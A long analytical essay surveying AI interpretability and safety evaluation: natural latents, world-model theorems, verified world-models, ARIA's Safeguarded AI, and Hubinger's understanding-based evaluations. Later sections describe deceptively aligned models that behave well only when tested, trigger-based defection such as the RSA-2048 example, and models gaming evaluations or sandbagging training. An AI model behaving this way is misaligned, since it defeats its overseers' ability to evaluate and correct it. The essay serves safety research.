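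They quantify the error for a simpler fact, whether heads or tails came up more often. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose probability of heads is within about 3 percentage points of one half. These coins make up roughly 6% of the possibilities, and for them the uncertainty is close to one bit.

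### What natural latents guarantee

The definition is meant to support a theorem about translation. Alice and Bob have separate models of the world that make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each model contains a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent his model contains, if and only if hers is natural.

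In one direction of the proof, Bob's latent accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain any information they share. If each part alone reveals Alice's latent, the parts share that information, so Bob's latent must contain it. For the other direction, Bob is free to use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if each part alone reveals it, which is the redundancy condition.

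In the coin example, Bob might describe the coin by the position of its centre of mass or by something no human has thought of. If his description makes the two batches independent, it must determine which face was in the majority to within about 0.12 bits. This answers the worry about alien concepts, because if "diamond" is a natural latent, a predictor that explains the same parts of the world must contain that information, even if no single node represents it.

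The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the information, because it places no limit on how complicated the function from Bob's latent to Alice's may be. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg had good reason to require a simple readout. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a method for computing natural latents that nobody has identified in advance, but the method works only in principle.

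The vault also has two more specific problems. The first is that people and the predictor would have to agree in their predictions, whereas developers want the predictor because it predicts better than people. The second is that the theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy but not small disagreements about predictions. One author acknowledged this in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, though he mentioned partial ways around it. Wentworth had warned of a similar weakness a year earlier in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

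The same discussion raises the problem that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't settle. If a thief swaps a diamond for a flawless fake, every camera still shows a diamond. The fact common to all the footage is that something there looks like a diamond, and a human simulator would report that fact. It may be impossible to tell from any of the footage whether the diamond is real.

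### What capable agents must contain

This argument assumes that the system has a world-model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently capable agents have a world-model in the sense of an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This is knowledge of how the world changes, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg left the study of it to later work.

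The theorem applies to a simple kind of environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees which state it is in and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent can reach every state from every other and has at least two actions. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "go to the workshop, then press the switch", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would.

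Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then compute an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| Steps n | Shortfall δ | True probability P | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 5,001 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 51 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.006 |

An agent that handles very long goals must have an accurate model even if it usually fails at them, as the third row shows. But a very capable agent could know almost nothing about events that happen once in a thousand tries, which include many accidents. In the last row, the error for such an event may be six times as large as its probability.

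The method relies on either-or goals. To find out how often a door opens when a robot pushes it, a questioner could tell the robot to use its first move to bet on whether the door will open at most 30 times in its next 100 pushes, or more often. A competent robot picks the more likely outcome. The questioner then raises or lowers the threshold until the robot's choice changes, and the threshold at that point gives an estimate of the probability that a push opens the door.

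An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world-model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals one step ahead, its choices give no information about the probabilities.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Real agents see only part of their surroundings. The original proof doesn't cover such agents, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to them.

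Richens and colleagues see a use for this in safety work, because the recovered model becomes more accurate as agents become more capable. If people understood the states, they could run a proposed plan through the recovered model to predict its results. That would be very useful, but it is not the same as reading the agent's world-model.

The questioner recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices without examining its activations, whereas experiments that read a board position from a game-playing network do examine them. The theorem doesn't show where an agent stores its knowledge or in what form. Richens and colleagues add that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The questioner must also describe the states to set the goals, so the method can't reveal a concept that the questioner lacks.

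Size is also a problem. The complete model in the experiment has 2,000 probabilities, but a model with a million states and the same five actions would have five trillion. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent does its best to achieve the goals it is given, so an agent that deliberately chose badly would give the questioner a false model.

### Scattered knowledge

Ruthenis's argument requires a system to have a world-model and to keep its knowledge in one place. He reports evidence that language models don't keep their knowledge in one place, from work on ROME, a technique for changing individual facts by editing a model's parameters. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Likewise, an edit to a fact about cheese didn't carry over to particular kinds of cheese.

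One explanation is that the model stores "where the Eiffel Tower is" and "what there is to see in Rome" separately. If so, an analyst could find one record, miss the other, and reach a wrong safety verdict. Another is that the model has a shared store, but the edit bypassed it. The results come from an older generation of language models and don't show which explanation is correct.

Ruthenis thinks that analysts have not yet found a unified world-model, or that systems only develop one as they become more capable, or some of both. He argues that world-models become unified because tasks affect each other. A system that plays chess and argues with people can keep separate models of the two activities as long as the activities never overlap. But if it argues with its opponent during a game, the opponent's anger may predict a careless move, and the system could provoke that anger to win. To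 plan this, it has to combine knowledge from both activities.

This is a good reason to expect some sharing, but it doesn't establish that all knowledge ends up in one store. A planner could use several stores with different formats, though less efficiently. The Richens theorem doesn't establish a single store either, because an agent could make the same choices from scattered records as from unified ones.

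If world-models become unified only in AGI, analysts can't practise on a unified one beforehand. They would have to get their methods right on the first dangerous system, which is the situation Yudkowsky warns about.

### Plans and aims

Ruthenis accepts that his tools wouldn't reveal a system's plans and goals, so they couldn't show whether a system that understands locks and alarms intends to guard a vault or rob it. He replies that developers who can build a new decision-making part don't need to read the old one. That answers the objection for developers, but evaluators would still need another way to tell what the system intends.

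Ruthenis mentions two ways a world-model might still reveal a system's aims. Plans might use the same format as the world-model, so analysts who could read one could read the other, but he wouldn't count on that working perfectly. A system that understands itself would also have a description of its own goals in its world-model. He advises against relying on this, because the description would be unreliable if the system understood itself poorly, and a system that understood itself well might be clever enough to defeat the tools used to read it.

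Evaluators could instead try to read what the system predicts its plan will do, a possible way around Yudkowsky's points 28 to 30. Ruthenis divides a world-model into a store of concepts and a simulator that uses them to imagine particular situations, but most of his arguments for readability apply to the store. Habits interfere with simulations. A person who imagines walking through a dark forest may feel afraid and expect an attack, although nothing in their explicit knowledge of forests predicts one. Ruthenis still expects analysts to be able to see which concepts are active during a simulation, and how strongly. In the vault, they might see "thief" and "diamond" active together, but the same two concepts would be active in a plan to stop a theft.

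## The case for building world-models that people can read

An analyst who finds "thief" and "diamond" active together is trying to decode a model that nobody designed to be read. Some researchers think analysts shouldn't have to do this. Training neural networks with few connections can make them somewhat easier to trace, but these researchers would go further and write the world-model, or have a machine write it, in a form that people can read from the start.

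Software engineering provides a precedent for designing systems so that they can be verified. Proving anything about an arbitrary program can be extremely hard, even if the program is tiny. One famous example repeatedly halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one, and mathematicians tried for decades to prove that it always reaches 1. But programmers who write with a proof in mind can avoid constructions like this. In the online discussion of Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay critical of provably safe AI, Steve Omohundro, who advocates the idea, wrote that people don't need to verify software in general because they can design their systems to be verifiable.

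### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such designs. The AI that drives the car or proposes the molecule can stay as opaque as it likes. Three other components check it:

- The world-model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
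- The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world-model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Without a world-model, a verifier can check only claims about a system's inputs and outputs, such as "the system never recommends more than 50 milligrams". Checking a claim about outcomes, such as "the system never recommends a dose that harms the patient", requires a model of how doses affect patients.

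This design avoids the difficulty that ended Ruthenis's proposal. A plan to rob the vault and a plan to guard it may use the same concepts, but they have different results, and the verifier checks only results. If the specification is that the diamond stays in the room, for example, nobody has to search the world-model for a variable that represents the diamond's location, because the people who wrote the model included one.

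Dalrymple and colleagues also give a reason to expect a readable world-model to be easier to get than a readable decision-maker. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. They accept that this might not hold in other domains.

Proponents of readable world-models argue against relying on tests because tests can miss serious failures. Evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. Proponents prefer a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

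### Two scales

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scale for world-models has six levels.

| Level | World-model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A trained generator of causal models, which testers compare with models that people have made |
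| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

The top level suits properties that don't depend on what the world is like. A sorting program, for example, should return its list in order whatever the list is about. Most dangers depend on what the world is like, so most specifications need one of the levels in between.

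The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10.

| Level | Verifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, at first improvised, then standardised, then randomly varied |
| 4–5 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures, which at level 5 also uses the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 8 | The same, with a figure for how much remains uncovered when the search stops |
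| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which a proof can reduce to zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees require level 8 or above. Level 10 is less important than it sounds, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a long proof, and people can then understand that program instead of the proof. They still have to read the world-model and the specification, because the proof's conclusion is only as reliable as those premises.

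Specifications can also be placed on a scale, from none at all to a complete account of everything people want in every situation. One of the middle levels is a logical formula that uses a neural network to decide what counts as, say, a person. This may be the only practical way to state many rules, but an evaluator would again have to find out what a neural network has learned.

### A proof that fails in the world

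Suppose a machine throws a ball straight up. An opaque neural network chooses the speed, which can't exceed 10 metres per second, and a lamp hangs 6 metres above the machine. The specification is that the ball never gets as high as the lamp. In the world-model, gravity slows the ball by 9.8 metres per second every second and nothing else acts on it. A ball thrown at speed v then rises to a height of

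v² / (2 × 9.8)

At top speed this comes to 5.10 metres, and slower throws don't go as high. This proves that the throw will miss the lamp at every speed the network is permitted to set, and nobody had to test the network or look inside it.

Now somebody puts a fan on the floor. Its draught pushes the ball steadily upward, so the ball slows by only 7.8 metres per second every second. A throw at top speed rises to 100 / 15.6 = 6.41 metres and breaks the lamp. The proof contains no error, but it assumes that the air in the room is still.

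Attackers have broken into real, formally verified computer systems this way, by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend verification down to the chips and sensors, and they require a world-model to include every effect that matters to the specification, with a margin for caution where possible. For the ball, the modellers could allow for any upward push of up to 2 metres per second every second. The verifier would then have to limit throws to about 9.67 metres per second, which would reduce the machine's performance a little. The ball would miss the lamp with any fan up to that strength, but could still hit it if the fan were stronger or somebody lowered the lamp.

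They suggest treating people the same way. An accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI and probably unreadable, so the world-model could instead contain a set of things a person might do, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. That keeps the model simple, but a car that has to allow for everything a pedestrian could do may never start moving.

For errors that nobody has listed, they offer a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

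(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model's error rate per step, ε, is one in a thousand, the proof guarantees a 1,000-step plan only a 37% chance of success. Lowering ε to one in a million raises that to 99.9%, so long plans need extremely accurate models. The proof doesn't provide ε. Someone has to estimate it from experience, which may not include some of the conditions the plan will meet, such as fans.

### Keeping several theories

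Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has proposed an AI that resembles a cautious scientist and would form theories about the world without pursuing goals in it. It would keep many theories and weight each by its probability given the data, P(T | D). Keeping many theories is meant to prevent the confident errors that many machine-learning methods make in new situations because they settle on one answer.

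Suppose the recorded throws fit both still air and an occasional draught, and the system gives the draught theory a weight of 5%. If a full-speed throw would hit the lamp under that theory and miss it under the others, the system reports a 5% risk. A system with only the still-air theory would report no risk.

Calculating the exact weights takes far too much computation, so a large neural network would learn to produce theories roughly in proportion to their probability. The network is opaque, but the theories it produces can be causal diagrams or programs. Training can also favour theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error. Dalrymple and colleagues put this approach at level 2 of their scale, or level 4 if the resulting model passes further checks. An evaluator could read the theories and still not know which ones the network had failed to propose.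 If none of the theories includes moving air, the estimate is as wrong as before.

### Ruthenis's symbolic world-model

In September 2025, Ruthenis proposed having a machine write one large world-model in symbols. *Research Agenda* starts from the fact that people can hold only a few items in mind at once, yet understand very complicated things by dividing them into parts. A biologist, for example, explains a body by its organs, an organ by its tissues and a tissue by its cells. Ruthenis infers that the world itself can be described in steps that are each simple once the reader knows the earlier ones. This inference is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

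He then argues that the shortest complete description of the world would have this structure, because it states shared information once at a high level instead of repeating it for every part. A powerful enough compression program, given enough varied data, would therefore find it. To keep the result readable, he would measure length in a programming language that people already know, such as Python. If the program needed a less familiar language for its concepts, it would first have to define that language in Python. He expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps that a reader could follow, rather than a neural network, because every parameter in a network would add to the length.

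The weak point is the assumption that a short model will be readable. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, notes that a maximally compressed object looks like noise, since any visible pattern would allow further compression. This doesn't refute Ruthenis, because an incompressible program can still consist of separate, sensible parts. But programmers who compete to write the shortest possible code produce notoriously unreadable results, and Ruthenis expects some of that unreadability here. He thinks practical adjustments could fix it. Even with those adjustments, he compares reading the model to learning a vast body of code and new physics at the same time.

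He cites people's ability to read their own world-models as evidence that a readable one can exist. That ability is only partial, since people struggle to explain, for example, how they recognise a face. He replies that a model as understandable as people's own knowledge would be good enough.

He divides the work into three problems:

- Learning an abstraction from many samples of its parts, for example the concept of a cell from its molecules. He considers the theory well developed.
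- Recognising a known abstraction when it turns up in different data, as when a newspaper's front page describes different events each day. He has an informal understanding of this but no mathematical statement.
- Cutting raw data into samples suitable for the first problem. He had only preliminary ideas.

The last problem is the critical one. The machine has to recognise abstractions in changing data in order to learn them, which requires it to have some already. Ruthenis hoped to finish in three to five years, which seems optimistic for a plan that still lacks a solution to this circularity.

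One commenter, a researcher in program induction (getting computers to write programs from data), said that the plan requires a revolution in that field and that he couldn't see which new idea would bring one about. Ruthenis answered that he would use different tools, but he kept the details private, partly because a powerful compression method could also make AI more dangerous. Another commenter doubted that a system without goals could learn a good world-model, because it would have no reason to study one fact rather than another. It could, for example, keep learning about wrinkles in shirts indefinitely. Ruthenis would address this by letting people choose the data.

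He would also choose data to deal with the risk that a simulated agent might try to influence whoever is running the simulation. An accurate model of the world has to simulate people and other agents because they shape much of it. The obvious precaution, he says, is to leave agents out and model only biology or physics. Such a model might help to design a drug, but it would be of little use for guarding a vault because it would not simulate thieves.

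The last objection relies on a theorem that Shane Legg proved in 2006. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. Ruthenis replies that Wikipedia is also too complex for anyone to hold in their head, but people can find the page they want and read it. This is a good answer for someone with a particular question, but a safety evaluator also needs to know that the parts of the model they haven't read contain nothing relevant to safety.

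Wyeth uses the same theorem to argue against a different hope, that a short and elegant learning algorithm would make an intelligent system understandable. He thinks such an algorithm may well exist but would become complicated as it learned. The training procedure for current language models is already fairly simple.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, is paying for work on the tools that guaranteed safe AI would need. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme is backed by £59 million, according to ARIA's page on it. Dalrymple launched the programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. ARIA intended to give £18 million to a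 single organisation for the machine-learning part, with Bengio as scientific director.

The grant was never awarded. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the capabilities the new organisation was meant to develop would soon appear anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He has since become the programme's technical advisor, and Nora Ammann directs it.

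The revised plan of May 2026, set out in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million into software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects in which AI would control physical systems.

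The tools still include world-models that people can inspect. Ammann wants one mathematical framework that can express circuits, differential equations, random processes and neural networks, so that AI agents and human experts can work on the same model. She expects the agents to write most of the proofs, and people to audit the specifications and assumptions.

ARIA changed direction because of the pace of AI and the politics around it, so none of this shows that readable world-models don't work. But the programme now starts where a world-model is easiest to get right. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control. A firewall handles messages with a known format, and its model doesn't have to represent pedestrians or patients, so its success would be weak evidence that anyone can write and check a model of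 a hospital.

### What the labels do

All of these plans assume that some kinds of model are easier to read than neural networks. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that this impression comes mostly from labels. His example is a causal diagram of the kind Judea Pearl uses, in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram seem self-explanatory, but the calculations don't use them, so the same nodes and arrows could describe something unrelated, such as how someone sleeps.

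| Node | Causes | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | none | season | season |
| X2 | X1 | sprinkler | room temperature |
| X3 | X1 | rain | exercise |
| X4 | X2, X3 | wet pavement | sleep quality |
| X5 | X4 | slippery pavement | productivity the next day |

Without the last two columns, an analyst has to find out what X4 corresponds to in the world, which is the same problem as working out what a neuron responds to. Wentworth considers this the central problem of interpretability. He adds that labels can do harm by hiding the problem, which is obvious in a neural network. A reader who sees a node called "tree" may not check whether it tracks trees.

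He is right about learned models. In a model that people write, however, the label is meaningful because the author chose the probabilities to fit a real sprinkler. Anyone can turn the sprinkler on and see whether the pavement gets wet as often as the model predicts. One commenter attributed the difference to learning rather than to the type of model. A neural network would also be readable if somebody had chosen the meaning of every neuron in advance and set the weights to match.

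Byrnes agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title was too strong, because the number of unlabelled parts matters. If a probabilistic program needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, the program still has a thousand times fewer, but nobody can read either one. He expects any model good enough for general intelligence to have too many unlabelled parts to read, like his network of tyres and hubcaps.

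Defenders of probabilistic programming, in which a world-model is a program with uncertain quantities, replied with examples of large models that people understand. Unity is a game engine that simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan models how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz simulates epidemics across the world. Perhaps no single person understands the whole of any one of these models, but they are useful and their parts have meanings. They are counterexamples to the quip, made in the same discussion, that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful.

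These models don't refute Byrnes, because programmers wrote each one for a single subject and knew what each variable was for. He is worried about a learned program that covers everything from tyre colours to etiquette to mathematical technique. One existing program learns to draw handwritten characters, but its parts have clear meanings because its designers chose the building blocks. A model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated. Byrnes asks how anyone would automatically find English names for the intuitions the physicist Edward Witten uses to think about mathematics.

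A better argument for built models doesn't depend on labels. A program that reasons with a probabilistic network uses a known procedure, so an inspector has to examine only the network's contents. A neural network can do almost any kind of computation anywhere inside it. Discovering that one was carrying out Bayesian inference on some huge diagram would be a great advance, even with every node unlabelled. Analysts know from the start that a built model works this way. Wentworth partly accepted the argument, though he noted that both kinds of network are circuits if one leaves out the reasoning procedure. This knowledge helps safety because it leaves fewer places for a system to hide a plan, but it doesn't help the inspector work out what any particular node means.

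### Whether anything better than a neural network exists

The blogger 1a3orn argues that the alternatives to artificial neural networks may be worse. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) notes that every known general intelligence, animal or machine, consists of a huge number of simple connected units. Programmers spent decades on other designs for translation and image recognition, which neural networks then surpassed within a few years. If intelligence requires such units, the practical choice is between different kinds of network. Artificial networks calculate in fixed steps, whereas a brain's neurons fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of even one connection is a major task.

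Like Byrnes, he blames the complexity of the world rather than the architecture. He expects any other kind of model that predicted text equally well to be about as hard to understand.

The history is good evidence that neural networks are the best known way to learn, but weaker evidence about the form of the finished model. Ruthenis accepts that methods that search directly for symbolic models have failed, and proposes using any learning process that works, as long as its output is symbolic. The prediction about text is plausible, but nobody has tested it, because no other kind of model predicts text that well. Even if neural networks are the most readable option, they may not be readable enough for a safety verdict.

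### The cost in capability

If a readable system performs much worse, developers will be tempted to use an opaque one. The commenter on Wentworth's essay who works on probabilistic programming expected readable models to perform worse in some domains, such as low-level visual patterns, but about as well in others, such as how the parts of a chair fit together. Another commenter thought performance would suffer greatly without end-to-end training, which adjusts all parts of a system together. Developers could recover some speed by training a neural network to imitate a slow, readable planner, but the network would be opaque.

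Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes using AI to write verified software, but thinks it can't compete as a replacement for generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that once good specifications and proof methods exist, developers can reuse them for each new system with little extra work, whereas they have to repeat tests every time. That answers the objection about how much work verification takes, but a loss of performance would still affect every new system.

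### Checking the world-model

Dickson doubts that anyone can write the required world-models. He first argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers have never had a proof of how a machine will behave in the physical world. His example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software had no internal faults of certain kinds, but they proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so a perfect proof about the software would not reduce the other 80%.

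Second, he argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

Third, a simulation needs accurate data about its starting conditions. When researchers at Google mapped one millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce a million times as much data, and a danger such as disinformation involves many brains.

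Defenders reply that Dickson attacks a more ambitious plan than the one proposed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, which requires no simulated bodies. It also accepts limits on probability where a proof of perfect safety isn't available. Both points are correct, but the paper also includes a more ambitious example, a system that would verify, for any genetic sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list is easy to verify, but it will make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

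The same problem exists in purely digital settings. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagined trying to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. Programmers can prove that a program does what they want, but to prove that it does no damage elsewhere, they would have to describe everything it might damage, including faults nobody has found.

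Dalrymple and colleagues have three answers to the claim that the world is too complex to model. One is that a world-model can include its own uncertainty, so that a doubtful model yields a weaker guarantee. This covers only the doubts that somebody thought to include. Another is that a dangerous AI must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't help much, because the accurate model could be the opaque one inside the AI, like the predictor in the SmartVault. Their best answer is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a written world-model at least lets critics see them.

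But a reader can object to a false assumption more easily than notice a missing one. The model of the ball has a line about gravity that a reader can check, but no line about air. The pneumonia model in the case Lipton retold had the same kind of gap, and only someone who knew how hospitals treated asthma could have seen it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also propose monitoring the system in use and switching to a trustworthy backup if events depart from the model's predictions. In the room with the fan, a monitor could detect within a fraction of a second that the ball was slowing less than predicted. It could stop the next throw, but it couldn't keep the ball already in the air from hitting the lamp.

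## Standards of understanding proposed for safety evaluation

A monitor that detects a failure and prevents the next one is good enough if a single failure does little harm. If the first failure could be a disaster, an evaluator has to decide beforehand whether the system is safe, and the developer has to supply the evidence. Some researchers think the developer should also have to show that it understands its model, because a deceptive model could also produce good test results.

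### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

The best-known proposal of this kind is Evan Hubinger's *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, trusts behavioural tests to show what a model can do, but not to evaluate its alignment, by which he means what it would choose to do.

Hubinger argues that training exposes a model that hides a capability but not one that hides a harmful goal. If a model can write computer viruses but pretends it can't, testers can fine-tune it on virus writing. Every feigned failure counts as an error, so the training removes the pretence. But a model that has a harmful goal and behaves well whenever it might be under test already scores as well as a harmless model, so more training on good behaviour has no error to correct. Hubinger calls such a model deceptively aligned if it behaves well because it understands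 the training process and is trying to get through it with its goal intact.

In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), he sets out what testers have to assume for each kind of test:

- If they run the model as it is, they have to assume that it isn't gaming the evaluation.
- They can first fine-tune it by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries things and training rewards the successes. They then have to assume that it isn't avoiding the successful action on purpose, since training can't reward an action that never occurs.
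- They can instead fine-tune it on prepared examples. They then have to assume that the model can't manipulate how training changes it. Hubinger expects this to be very difficult even for systems somewhat beyond human ability, unless they can edit their own parameters or store commitments in a database.

The last two methods are mainly useful for testing capabilities, because a model's performance after training on a task doesn't show what it would have done by default. Hubinger doesn't state the assumption for understanding-based evaluation and writes "???" in its place.

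Grey and Segerie's (2025) review of evaluation methods, *Safety by Measurement*, likewise finds that it is hard to use behavioural techniques to explain why a model produces its outputs.

More realistic tests might not catch a model that behaves well only during testing. Paul Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has found. Factors are much easier to check than to find. For example, confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is quicker than finding the factors of 8,051. A model could behave well until its input includes the factors of RSA-2048, which no tester could produce. More generally, a model could treat every situation as a test until its input includes evidence that testers couldn't fake.

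The example is artificial and shows only that such a model could exist. Hubinger thinks deceptive alignment is quite likely in advanced systems, which many researchers would dispute. But his advice for regulators doesn't depend on that estimate. Regulators would need strong evidence that deceptive models won't arise before writing rules that would fail if they did.

He also suspects that detecting deception is harder than preventing it, because detection means facing a capable adversary, which prevention may avoid. If regulators adopted a purely behavioural audit, and passing it came to mean "safe", companies would have little reason to work on prevention.

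### A requirement that rises with capability

An understanding-based evaluation examines the developer as well as the model, because the developer has to show what sort of model its training produced and why. Hubinger would keep behavioural tests and use the capability results to decide how much understanding to demand. The developer would need to show little understanding of a model that couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. In his simplified scheme, the developer uses capability tests to predict whether the next model might be able to cause a catastrophe. If so, the developer trains nothing larger unless it is confident that the next model won't try to cause one.

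A standard would have to allow for different methods, because methods change and companies are more likely to accept a standard that leaves them a choice. Hubinger says he isn't asking for a standard based on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's computations piece by piece. An argument about how training shaped the model could also count. The standard would also have to require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. Hubinger wasn't sure that anyone had ever understood a model that well, so there may be no example to copy.

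These conditions are hard to combine. A rule can set a pass mark for a method it prescribes, but if it accepts any method, someone must be able to tell a correct explanation from one that is merely convincing. Christiano's worry about models that explain themselves also applies to developers, because a company that has to persuade an evaluator will look for persuasive explanations.

### Three candidate tests

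Hubinger considered three existing techniques and found none of them sufficient.

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests an explanation by changing whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant. For example, an analyst might claim that only neurons 3 and 7 matter in a network that predicts a ball's height from film clips. To test this, she runs the network on one clip but replaces the activations of all the other neurons with activations from different clips. If the predicted height hardly changes, the claim passes. But if she claims that every neuron matters, the test replaces nothing and the prediction stays the same, so the claim gets a perfect score even though it explains nothing.

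A commenter described work at Redwood on this weakness. The researchers penalise an explanation for the amount of the model it includes, and they let an adversary put back parts it leaves out. If the adversary can change the predictions much, the explanation fails. This should rule out the empty explanation, but Hubinger also objected that causal scrubbing prescribes the form of the explanation and measures success over a chosen set of inputs. An explanation that is wrong about one input in a million can have an almost perfect average, even if that input triggers the dangerous behaviour.

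In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it. The result shows how good the second team's tools are, but not how well a developer understands the particular model it wants to release. Hubinger would accept such games as supporting evidence that a tool is reliable.

The third candidate is prediction. A developer who understands a model should be able to say in advance how it will behave in new situations, including whether it will turn on its operators. But a developer can also predict well without understanding the model. The developer could train a second, similar model and watch what it does, or become very good at guessing how text on the web continues, which is also what a language model learned to do. A deceptive model might match those guesses on every test and depart from them only when it had a real opportunity to do harm.

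A harder version of the test would require the developer to predict what the model does after someone alters its activations. Knowledge of web text wouldn't help much with that. But the test would cover only the alterations someone tried, and success on those might not carry over to the cases that matter.

In the discussion of his proposal, Hubinger added two ideas. The first was that a developer could try to remove a behaviour only by deleting training data. Success would show that the developer knew what the model had learned from which data, but retraining a large model for every such test would be too expensive. The second was to require companies to explain each failure after it happens. A company that could explain exactly why every past failure occurred might understand its models well enough to prevent a catastrophic one. This is the easiest of his suggestions to turn into a rule,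 but also the weakest, because it does not protect against a first failure that nobody survives.

### Best-case and worst-case transparency

Hubinger had described the kind of understanding he wanted a year earlier, in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). Best-case transparency means understanding some parts of a model very well, and analysts may choose the easiest parts. Worst-case transparency means being able to answer questions about the whole model. Write D(c) for "component or combination of components c carries out deception". The worst-case claim is

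for every c in the model, not D(c)

Understanding some of a model's components, however many, does not rule out deception. The deception could be in the components that are not understood, or in how the understood ones interact.

The claim covers every part of the model, whereas a worst-case guarantee about behaviour covers every input. Hubinger focuses on parts because this could let analysts find a dangerous mechanism without knowing what triggers it. For example, if a model contained a mechanism that activates only when given the factors of RSA-2048, analysts might find it even though they can't supply the factors.

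He divides progress into eight levels, which fit into a grid:

| What the tools can read | In the finished model | As training changes the model | After developers train the model on the tools' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some parts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The whole model, if it isn't deceptive | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| The whole model, even if it is deceptive | 7 | 7 | 8 |

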